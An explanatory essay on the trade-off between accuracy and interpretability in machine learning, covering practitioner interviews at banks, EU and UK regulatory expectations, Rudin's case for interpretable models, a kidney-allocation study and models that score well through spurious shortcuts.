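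The researchers did not average these rankings, and an average would mean little. They used the task to get people talking and based their conclusions on the reasons people gave. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 people ranked accuracy first, so it doesn't show that most of them preferred accuracy to understanding.

The five options also overlap. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval", which makes explanation part of compliance. A manager at an AI vendor said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. Another participant counted the accuracy of explanations as part of accuracy, because a wrong explanation of a wrong output adds a second error and leaves users unable to tell what happened. Someone who ranked compliance and accuracy above ease of understanding may therefore have cared a great deal about explanation.

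"Ease of understanding" meant whether decision-makers can grasp from simple, non-technical explanations why a model produced an output. That is closer to having a usable reason for each decision than to understanding the model's mechanisms. The consultant said the level of detail depends on the audience. A customer might hear only that the answer is no because the balance is too low, while an auditor who traces the decision back through earlier steps needs a technical account of each step.

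Practical constraints also affected explanations. A project manager said that staff would rather type an answer themselves than wait an hour for a model. A developer at the same bank singled out the computation needed for counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the inputs that would have reversed a decision, such as lower debt. With 20 inputs and five alternative values for each, there are 147,350 ways to change up to three inputs, and a naive search would run the model on all of them for a single applicant. Practical software searches more efficiently, but each attempt still takes a lot of computation if the model is large.

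The researchers recruited interviewees through their own network, social media and other interviewees' contacts, and the sample is mostly European. They could not verify what interviewees told them. They also warn that abandoned projects may be under-represented, so the interviews may miss models that a bank dropped because nobody could explain them.

### An opaque credit model in Asia

One participant, a developer and project manager, had worked on a black-box credit model for a bank in Asia. The model chose customers for pre-approved credit using unconventional data, including how often they logged in to the bank's app, used cash machines and paid by card in shops. Some of its patterns were hard to anticipate. Having a personal loan but no credit card, for example, counted against a customer.

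The bank's credit-card base grew by 40%, which brought in about $5 million in transactions, and the developer said the bank stayed within the level of risk it had accepted. Evite and colleagues report these business results but no default rate or test score for the model, and a lender can expand quickly for some time before bad loans show up. It's also unclear how long some of the patterns would last. If the bank redesigned its app, customers might log in more or less often for reasons unrelated to credit.

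Two other participants described the region's rules as light. One called automated decisions a "gray area" that regulators neither promoted nor prohibited. The other said regulators in a more mature market would have asked how the model worked, but "I don't really get the questions."

The developer still had to explain the model to his colleagues. The business team was used to regression weights, so they could not follow his charts of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. He sorted the inputs by hand into those whose effect rose steadily, those whose effect fell, and those with a more complicated pattern. "If I cannot communicate what I'm doing," he said, "no one will consume it." Lighter regulation had probably made it easier to use the model, but he needed to persuade the people who would act on it.

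His translation helped the business team accept the model, but it did not make the model's rule simple. An input can have a complicated effect because it interacts with several others, and a loan officer can't predict what will happen to a particular customer from the label "complex". Another participant used a language model to turn Shapley values into plain sentences. This extra step can introduce errors, and the head of one vendor said such output needs constant manual checking.

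### Who uses the explanations

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed machine-learning practitioners for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* The practitioners often used Shapley values and a method called LIME to understand their own models. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The weights approximate the model's behaviour near that case and may be wrong for a very different one.

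The practitioners usually tailored their explanations for other audiences. Habiba and colleagues sorted the problems practitioners faced into eight categories, and two recurring ones were communication with non-technical people and the lack of a standard approach. The developer at the Asian bank also had trouble communicating with his business team.

An earlier paper, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2019), examined who inside a firm receives explanations. The company Fiddler Labs first led about twenty interviews with technology and finance teams that were not yet using explanation tools. The researchers then interviewed people about how their organisations used such tools. Most of the deployments served the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults in them, while few served the people affected by the models' decisions.

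A bank can truthfully report that it uses explanation methods even if no customer or loan officer ever sees an explanation. Its engineers may still protect customers by using these methods to find errors before launch. But finding data errors is a different task from telling an applicant why the bank refused her, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies and found that understanding a model usually took several people. Hong, Hullman and Bertini distinguished model builders, model breakers and model consumers. At a lender, a data scientist might build the credit model, an experienced credit officer might look for cases where it behaves absurdly, and a branch employee might use its scores. Each understands lending differently, and they compare their understanding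 with the model while they plan, build and launch it.

People in these companies also used explanations to build trust in one another. A credit officer who can see why the data scientist chose certain inputs may be more willing to approve the model. This trust helps the organisation, but an explanation can build it even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model works.

Hong and colleagues invited people who had personal experience of interpretability problems or needed to communicate their models' results, so the study can't show how common such work is. Two later studies show how much recruitment matters. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, all of whom already used explanation methods such as LIME and Shapley values. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) draws on 42 interviews about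 software quality in general, in which only one practitioner reported using explanation techniques in production to increase trust.

### Black boxes outside the largest technology companies

Smaller organisations have less money for explanation tools, and many of their staff don't feel they need them. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on 17 interviews with people at start-ups, companies outside the technology industry, a city government and an investment firm. Many were comfortable with black boxes as long as they thought little could go wrong. An executive at a shopping start-up did not mind not knowing what happened inside a model but did "mind if it causes harm".

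The chief operating officer of a small medical-diagnostics company applied the same reasoning to health. The officer considered explanations unnecessary because a clinician made the final decision, and a mistake might mean a $300 procedure where one costing $50 to $60 would have done. Hopkins and Booth replied that the patient might see it differently. They also cited research in which people deferred to a model's predictions even when they would have done better alone. A clinician can only act as a safeguard if she can tell when the model is wrong about a patient.

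Several interviewees thought they could understand a black-box model well enough by probing it with examples and watching what came out. One company had tuned its recommendation model to get more clicks, and the model started recommending blurry pictures and "weird" content. The team responded with stricter probing. Probing can teach people more than a single test score does, because they can choose unusual cases and learn to predict the model's response, but it covers only the cases they think to try.

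A few interviewees did want explanations but were disappointed. A data scientist at a pet-diagnostics company had set up LIME for internal use but found it unhelpful for the company's customers. A consulting firm's technology chief, who said that "nobody wants a black box model", showed clients Shapley values to win their trust. The firm had to design a new display for each type of data, and its clients still did not know how to read the values.

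### Incentives to judge by accuracy

Once a team has a test set with correct answers, it can score another model in minutes and compare the result with the old one. A manager who knows nothing about either model can see which scored higher. There is no comparable measure of understanding. If one team reports that its credit model is 91% accurate and another reports that its model is easy to explain, the manager has only the second team's opinion to weigh against the first team's number.

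However, accuracy can be hard to measure or expensive to improve. One start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study tried to predict when its users were moving from wedding plans to honeymoons and then to children, but it had no correct answers to check its predictions against. Another start-up retrained its model on a growing collection of dog videos and found that performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. A larger company could train the same model several times and keep the best version, but this start-up could not afford to.

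Investors add to the pressure for a good score. Two interviewees described using accuracy figures to satisfy them, and Hopkins and Booth warned that this can lead a team to put off collecting more varied data. The dog-video company already added new kinds of data slowly because it feared breaking a working model. A test set drawn from the same narrow data would not reveal the harm from waiting, because it would lack the same cases.

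Explanations are also hard to check. Practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* distrusted explanation tools because the output did not always make sense, and some thought it got worse as models grew or used more inputs. Their suspicion is reasonable, but an explanation may look strange because the tool misdescribed a sensible model or because the model really does rely on something strange. Practitioners can't tell which from the explanation alone, and they need the tool most in the second case.

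Faced with regulatory constraints, one practitioner in the same study avoided the problem by choosing an interpretable model over a black box with an explanation tool attached. An auditor could then read the model's actual rule.

Academic research rewards high scores too. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), analysed highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found that performance was the value the papers appealed to most often. A researcher can show a higher score in one line of a table, but showing that people understand a model better usually requires an experiment with people, and other researchers may not accept how it measured understanding. Practitioners then choose among published methods whose supporting evidence is mostly about accuracy.

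A firm that buys a model may be unable to examine it. The head of analytics at a property company told Hopkins and Booth that proprietary models could be good products, but that the company had stopped using them because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Suppliers' undocumented changes had also introduced errors into the company's data. Two language-learning start-ups instead faced pressure over quality, because their users expected translations as good as Google's. The start-ups could neither match these nor afford to buy them, so they built their own models and offered a narrower product.

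These companies were small enough for one or two people to make such decisions. A large bank has more staff to test a model it buys and more power to demand information about it. But it may also have hundreds of systems, and most firms in the UK regulators' survey relied on suppliers' assurances. If the contract allows free testing, the buyer can measure accuracy on its own cases without the supplier's permission, but it usually cannot study the model's internal steps.

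### Whether European supervisors ban black boxes

Two project managers made the strongest claim about regulation in Evite and colleagues' interviews. They said that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, and the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for the EU, do not allow black-box models such as neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making. Both men worked at the same bank, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

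The supervisors' own publications do not contain a ban that broad. In the machine learning section of its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, the ECB expects banks to be able to explain machine learning models and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. The guide covers the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, and a bank needs the ECB's permission to use one. In a 2021 discussion paper on such models for credit risk, the EBA likewise advised banks to avoid complexity that did not significantly improve prediction.

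A neural network could in principle satisfy those conditions, but the bank would have to prove that it does. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations worried that a more complex model would set off a long and costly approval process. A bank with that worry may rule out neural networks in its own policy, and its staff could easily mistake the policy for the law. This seems the most likely source of the two managers' claim, though the interviews don't confirm it.

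Because the ECB allows black boxes under certain conditions, a bank that uses a simpler scorecard has weighed the expected gain in accuracy against the work of explaining a black box and decided that the gain was too small. If the law banned black boxes, the bank's use of scorecards would not be evidence of its own priorities.

### What the rules require

Bank supervisors also ask about models unrelated to capital. Under its supervisory statement on model risk, in force since May 2024, the Bank of England expects the banks covered to keep a list of their models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have people other than the developers check them. It suggests that banks consider explainability when judging the complexity of AI models. A model that is hard to explain can therefore attract more scrutiny, which gives its developers a reason to ask whether a few extra points of accuracy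 justify the added scrutiny.

The EU's AI Act, which applies beyond banks, classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Suppliers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and that organisation must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Evite and colleagues finished their interviews that month, so participants who mentioned the Act had not yet worked under these duties.

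Oversight requires someone who can recognise a bad output and has the authority to override it. A bank could train staff to recognise bad outputs using the supplier's instructions, known error rates and a list of situations in which the model performs poorly. This training helps, but it does not give staff a mechanistic understanding of the model.

Data-protection law imposes a different duty, which is owed to the person affected by a decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the UK's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and their likely consequences. A credit applicant might be satisfied with a short, accurate account of the main factors in the decision, and would learn nothing from a complete list of a neural network's parameters.

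The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write special rules for AI. Many firms liked that policy but struggled to work out how the existing rules applied, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision, its contacts with firms and its schemes for testing AI.

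The briefing lists three areas of focus: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. Explainability is not among them, although FOW (2026) had reported in June that the regulator was discussing it with firms, along with governance, model testing and results for customers. Explainability can still come up under either of the first two areas. A firm that must show that a model treats vulnerable customers well needs to know how the model's results differ between groups and, if they differ greatly, to find out why.

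The guidance is also relevant to models that insurers buy from suppliers. Insurance Post headlined its 2026 report *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. An insurer can reduce that risk without knowing how a supplier's model works, by testing the model on its own customers and keeping an alternative ready.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warning that the regulator has detected failings at more than 200 firms and is ready to act on them. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the published examples and to have evidence ready. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. UK rules already make named executives personally answerable for parts of a financial firm's business. However accurate a model is, these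 executives have a reason to ask how it works, because they may have to account for a single decision it got wrong.

Evite and colleagues want regulators to require firms to record, before launch, how they balanced accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding for each audience. If the records included the models a firm rejected and their scores, they would also show whether the firm had to give up any accuracy for a model it could explain.

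## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

On tables of data with one row per person or case, a well-built interpretable model often loses between nothing and about three percentage points of accuracy compared with a black box. Many practitioners assume that a model simple enough to follow must predict less well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that this is always so. She was writing mainly about tabular data, where the evidence mostly supports her. Her argument is much weaker for images and language, and even on tabular data, a loss of three points can affect a lot of people.

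The loss also depends on how simple the model has to be. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, therefore describe it as a curve. For each limit ℓ on a model's complexity, such as the number of inputs it may use, they look for the model m with the lowest error:

$$\min_m\ \text{error}(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{complexity}(m)\le \ell.$$

In their toy example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight. Its mean squared error is 2.04 with neither input and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best model that uses height alone. Leaving out weight therefore raises the error by about 0.17, and leaving out height as well raises it by about another 1.62.

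### Scorecards, additive models and rule lists

Doctors can use a scorecard called ATRIA to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, print a version with these points:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier stroke | 8 |
| Age under 65 | 0 |
| Age 65–74 | 3 |
| Age 75–84 | 5 |
| Age 85 or over | 6 |
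| Female | 1 |
| Diabetes, heart failure, high blood pressure, protein in the urine, poor kidney function | 1 each |

A total of 5 or less means low risk, 6 means intermediate risk, and 7 or more means high risk. A woman of 78 with high blood pressure and no previous stroke scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is high risk. At 73 she would have scored 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is low risk. A doctor can work this out on paper for any patient, including one unlike anyone in the original data.

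The scorecard is a simple case of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input:

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

In ATRIA the function for age has four steps, but in other additive models it may be a smooth curve fitted to the training data. Plotting each function shows how the model uses that input. Researchers who did this for a pneumonia risk model found that having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

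A model that adds up a separate function for each input can't capture how one input changes the effect of another. The ATRIA scorecard gives high blood pressure one point at any age, so it would miss the difference if high blood pressure were much more dangerous in older patients. The explainable boosting machine, a newer additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs. This makes it more flexible but gives people more to read.

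A rule list is a series of if–then statements that a person reads from the top. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

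$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The practitioner decides in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Older algorithms choose conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would predict as well. CORELS finds the best list by ruling out large groups of candidates without testing each one. On the arrest data, this took under a minute.

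Even a short list of rules can mislead a reader. The model predicts arrest for a man of 40 with five earlier offences, and a reader might explain this by saying that he is outside both younger groups and has more than three offences. But his age is irrelevant, because the model predicts arrest for both younger groups too. *No silver bullet* argues that people often cannot find correct, non-redundant explanations by inspecting interpretable models, and recommends computing them instead. Redundant conditions do little harm in a list of three rules, but a reader of a large decision tree could end up with dozens of them.

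### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that simple and complex models perform about equally well on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful inputs. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, yet the three-rule list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rule list matched COMPAS, a commercial product that is not necessarily the most accurate black box anyone could build. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it might be interpretable if its owner published it.

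Rudin's credit-scoring example is more persuasive. In 2018 the company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest data, and an additive model by Rudin and her colleagues won one of the prizes.

Her second premise is that people improve a model by interpreting it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On fixed data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, a gain that benchmarks with fixed data don't measure.

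Third, she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot substitute for an interpretable model, because an explanation perfectly faithful to the black box could replace it.

Rudin's fourth premise is that people are more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of three-item forms. Judges also have to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

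She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. By 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though her experience was mostly in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and credit. She concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build, and that companies would struggle to charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

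### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

Rudin also offers a mathematical reason to expect her first premise to hold widely. It relies on the Rashomon set. For a class F of models, a margin ε and a measure of error called the loss, the set is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ \text{loss}(f)\le \text{loss}(f_{\text{best}})+\varepsilon\}.$$

If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the allowed gap in error rate, ε, is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong. Leo Breiman saw the variety of such models as a reason to distrust an explanation based on any one of them. Rudin points out that a large and varied set probably includes a model that people can understand.

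Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, calculate how large the Rashomon set must be in an artificial case. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. The chance that k simple models all fall outside the set is about 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.5% for k = 526. After allowing for the risk of an unlucky sample of training data, 526 simple models give at least a 99% chance that the best of them comes close to the best model overall. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

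Real scorecards are not a random sample of all possible models, so Semenova and colleagues give a second argument. Assume that every good complex model has a simple neighbour whose outputs differ from its own by at most δ, and that the loss changes by at most K times the change in outputs. Then

$$\text{loss(simple)}\le\text{loss(complex)}+K\delta.$$

With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, a complex model whose loss is 0.01 above the best has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most 0.02 above the best. A larger Rashomon set can contain more such neighbours.

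The argument's weak point is its assumption that the neighbouring models are simple enough to read. A function made of constant steps can approximate any smooth curve, but it may need many steps. One bound on the approximation error that Semenova and colleagues cite shrinks like N^(−1/d) for N steps and d inputs, so with five inputs, halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps. They also concede that nobody can check whether a simple model belongs to the set when the set is defined by true error.

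To judge whether to look for an interpretable model, a practitioner can train several very different kinds of model, such as a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set (the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and the search is worth the effort.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together. It attributes large sets to noise in the world. Breiman's results fit this explanation. His random forest was barely better than a single tree at predicting diabetes, which depends on many things missing from the data, but it made far fewer mistakes than the tree in recognising letters, where the right answer is usually clear.

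A simple model from a large Rashomon set is still only one of many models with similar accuracy. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data may lead the algorithm to a completely different model that is just as accurate.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no answer. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, limited decision trees to six levels so people could still read them, and scored the results on held-out data.

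The choice of method made a large difference when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines did best overall, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom, though they did relatively well when the relationship was close to a straight line. When one input closely tracked the answer, all the methods scored about the same. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but less well on larger ones, probably because its settings favoured formulas that were too short.

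On yes-or-no tasks, explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods, naive Bayes did poorly, and the rest performed similarly. Characteristics of the data, such as its size or the balance between yes and no answers, did not reliably predict which method would do best. Billa and colleagues advise practitioners to try several methods.

They also tested the methods under distribution shift, for example by training on three quarters of the range of answers and testing on the remaining quarter. The three leading methods for predicting numbers stayed ahead, while decision trees fell in the ranking.

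The study included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. It does show how easily someone could overestimate the loss by comparing a neural network only with linear regression. The study also compared two algorithms for building decision trees. The one that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long as the standard one, and its trees were much smaller but very slightly less accurate.

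Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, compared interpretable models with black boxes, including boosted trees and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions from a new one. They ranked the models by error on 65 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN's average rank was 0.16, while the most interpretable existing models were between 0.60 and 0.82. This is a clear trade-off, though ranks exaggerate small differences, since one of twenty models still comes last even if all their errors are within 1% of one another.

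The same researchers then had AI coding agents design new interpretable models. One of these, a variant of the explainable boosting machine, reached a rank of 0.19, almost level with TabPFN. To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model a printed description of each fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the model would predict for a given input. The language model answered 71% of the questions correctly for the new model and 17% for TabPFN.

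This test directly measures whether a reader can predict a model's behaviour, but the reader was a language model, which may be able to use a formula far too long for a loan officer. That ranking also favours the new models because the agents had used the 65 datasets to improve their designs, although Singh and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other datasets. Their result suggests that part of the trade-off in 2026 came from a shortage of good interpretable methods.

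### What a small gap meant for kidney patients

In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. Coordinators offer each kidney to people on the waiting list in order of priority, and it deteriorates until someone accepts it. Coordinators can speed up the process by making offers out of order, but that means skipping higher-priority patients.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to identify kidneys that need this faster route. It estimates the probability p that somebody will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 to taking an easily placed one out of it. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for staying in sequence and 0.5p for leaving it, so a kidney should stay if p is at least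 two thirds.

The system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, and the tree or the rule set makes a recommendation only if the interval lies entirely on one side of two thirds. If neither makes a recommendation, or if they disagree, the system defers. It decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys by explicit rules and deferred the rest. In practice, the deferred kidneys would go to a human expert, but in the study they went to XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees.

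| Model | Accuracy | Points behind XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard kidney quality index alone | 0.739 | 7.6 |
| Single decision tree | 0.788 | 2.7 |
| Combined interpretable system | 0.802 | 1.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.815 | – |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) The system's score includes XGBoost's decisions on the deferred kidneys, so the comparison slightly favors the system. About two thirds of its shortfall relative to XGBoost came from the 14% of kidneys on which only the tree or only the rule set was confident. Where both were confident and agreed, the system was almost as accurate as XGBoost.

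A gap of 1.4 points means the interpretable system misjudged a little under 300 more kidneys than XGBoost did. It left about 215 more hard-to-place kidneys in the normal sequence, where they risked going unused. It also sent about 70 more easily placed kidneys out of sequence, which would have bypassed patients needlessly.

The gap was wider for the kidneys the project was mainly meant to save. Of the 2,738 reasonable-quality kidneys in the test set that nobody had used, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the interpretable system flagged 1,920, a difference of 159, or almost six percentage points. Not all of these would have led to a successful transplant, because a flag is only a recommendation to try a different route, and the study did not model patient outcomes.

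In return, people could inspect what the system had learned from past decisions. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to compare 113 of its rules with published medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight rules involved donors with sudden kidney damage. Hospitals had often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest these kidneys can last as long as others.

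If those refusals were mistakes, a model that copies them scores higher on accuracy but gives worse advice. XGBoost learned from the same records, but it has no short list of rules for a doctor to check. No clinician had verified the agent's findings, though, so it is unclear whether correcting the rules would make up for the 159 kidneys. A system with 113 rules is also much harder to grasp than a scorecard, because a doctor can check each rule but could hardly keep all of them in mind.

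### Images, speech and language

A scorecard works because "age" and "high blood pressure" mean something on their own. A rule list based on a handful of X-ray pixels would be useless because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz therefore limit Rudin's claim to structured data. They say opaque models typically predict best on medical images, at least under the conditions in which developers train them.

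For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training data. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in that data. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A similar network for breast scans came close to the best available accuracy, according to Grote and Buchholz.

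People can follow the last step of these networks, which adds up the similarities to reach a decision. But a deep network computes those similarities, and nobody can follow how it decides that two throats look alike. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that calling such networks "interpretable" changes the meaning of the word. No known model that is interpretable in the original sense equals the best neural networks at recognising images, transcribing speech or answering questions in ordinary language.

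### Whether better technique removes the trade-off

Grote and Buchholz argue that the choice between accuracy and interpretability is frequently a technical problem, though philosophers of science often treat it as a moral one because either choice puts somebody at risk. In their account, a real trade-off exists only when people cannot achieve both goals together and face a hard choice between them. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way, though mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other.

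If every interpretable model also belongs to a wider class of models, the best model in the wider class is at least as accurate as the best interpretable one. This is only part of a proof that interpretability reduces accuracy, because the two models may be equally accurate. In practice, a more flexible model trained on limited data can overfit and be less accurate than the interpretable one.

Better inputs or algorithms can remove the first condition, as in the FICO contest, and the context can remove the second. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, but scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment. Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy should clearly come first there. But scientists still lack the understanding of protein folding that an interpretable model might have given them. Grote and Buchholz hope that researchers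 will later distil such systems into simpler ones, though nobody had tried this with AlphaFold when they wrote.

Until the technique exists, somebody has to choose among the available models, and a small gap in accuracy can affect many people. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The kidney test set, where the difference was 159 kidneys, was 15% of a cohort covering six and a half years. If the difference held at the same rate across the cohort, XGBoost would have flagged about 160 more usable kidneys a year. A patient on dialysis could reasonably ask what benefit of the readable rules outweighed the loss of those kidneys.

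A defender of the rules could reply that Watson and colleagues' principle concerns health outcomes, while the 159 kidneys come from a test against past decisions. Doctors who can read the rules might correct bad ones, catch data errors or override the system more wisely, though they might do none of these things. Finding out would take a trial in which coordinators used both systems and researchers counted the transplants. Pollack and colleagues leave studies of how staff would use the rules to future work.

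Rudin's less demanding proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers and regulators would then know the size of the accuracy gap before deciding whether to accept it. A supplier could exaggerate the gap by reporting results only for a poor linear model, so the rule would work better if it required results for several methods, including a well-tuned additive model.

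## How a model can score well for the wrong reasons

Comparing two models' accuracy, as in the kidney study, only makes sense if both scores will hold up in practice. A statistically sound score can still depend on something that will be missing or misleading when people use the model.

### A ruler in the photograph

Suppose a hospital tests two models that sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Doctors tended to lay a ruler beside lesions that worried them before taking the photograph, so a ruler appears in 90% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. The first model ignores the skin and labels an image malignant only if it contains a ruler, which is correct for 90% of the images. The second model uses the lesion itself and scores 88%, so if the hospital chose by test score alone, it would pick the model that detects rulers.

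Now suppose a clinic uses both models. Half of its patients' lesions are malignant, and its staff include a ruler at random. If a share r of the photographs contain one, the ruler model gets r of the malignant lesions right and 1 − r of the benign ones:

$$\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(1-r)=\tfrac12.$$

It scores 50%, no better than chance, however often rulers appear. If rulers don't affect the lesion model, it still scores 88%.

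| Images | Ruler model | Lesion model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 90% | 88% |
| Another hospital with the same habit | 90% | 88% |
| Clinic with rulers at random | 50% | 88% |
| Test images in which the ruler misleads | 0% | 88% |

A bigger test set would not help. With 100,000 images, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality falls to 0.4 points, and the hospital would be right to be even more confident that the ruler model is more accurate on images from this source.

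The test set still contains evidence against the ruler model. In one image out of ten, the ruler points to the wrong answer, and the ruler model gets all of those images wrong. Anyone who scored them separately would find the fault without looking inside either model, but they would first have to think of checking whether rulers affected the results.

Real networks are seldom this crude. One trained on these photographs might judge obvious lesions by their appearance and rely on the ruler only for doubtful ones. It could score higher than either model in the table, but its errors at the clinic would mostly affect the patients whose lesions are hardest to judge.

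### Source tags in horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading the facial expressions of the people asking and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Machine learning researchers now use his name for models that rely on shortcuts.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. To find out which pixels each model used, the researchers passed its output backwards through the model, dividing it at each step until every pixel had a share. In the neural network, the largest shares fell on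 the horse and rider. In the Fisher vector classifier, they fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The benchmark's test photographs had the same tags as its training photographs, so relying on the tags raised the score.

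The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its pixel maps for all 20 kinds of object and found only after software had sorted the maps into groups. The network needed square images, so a preparation step padded the edges of each photograph, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this border as a sign of an aeroplane, and padding the photographs differently changed its output considerably.

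### X-rays that reveal their hospital

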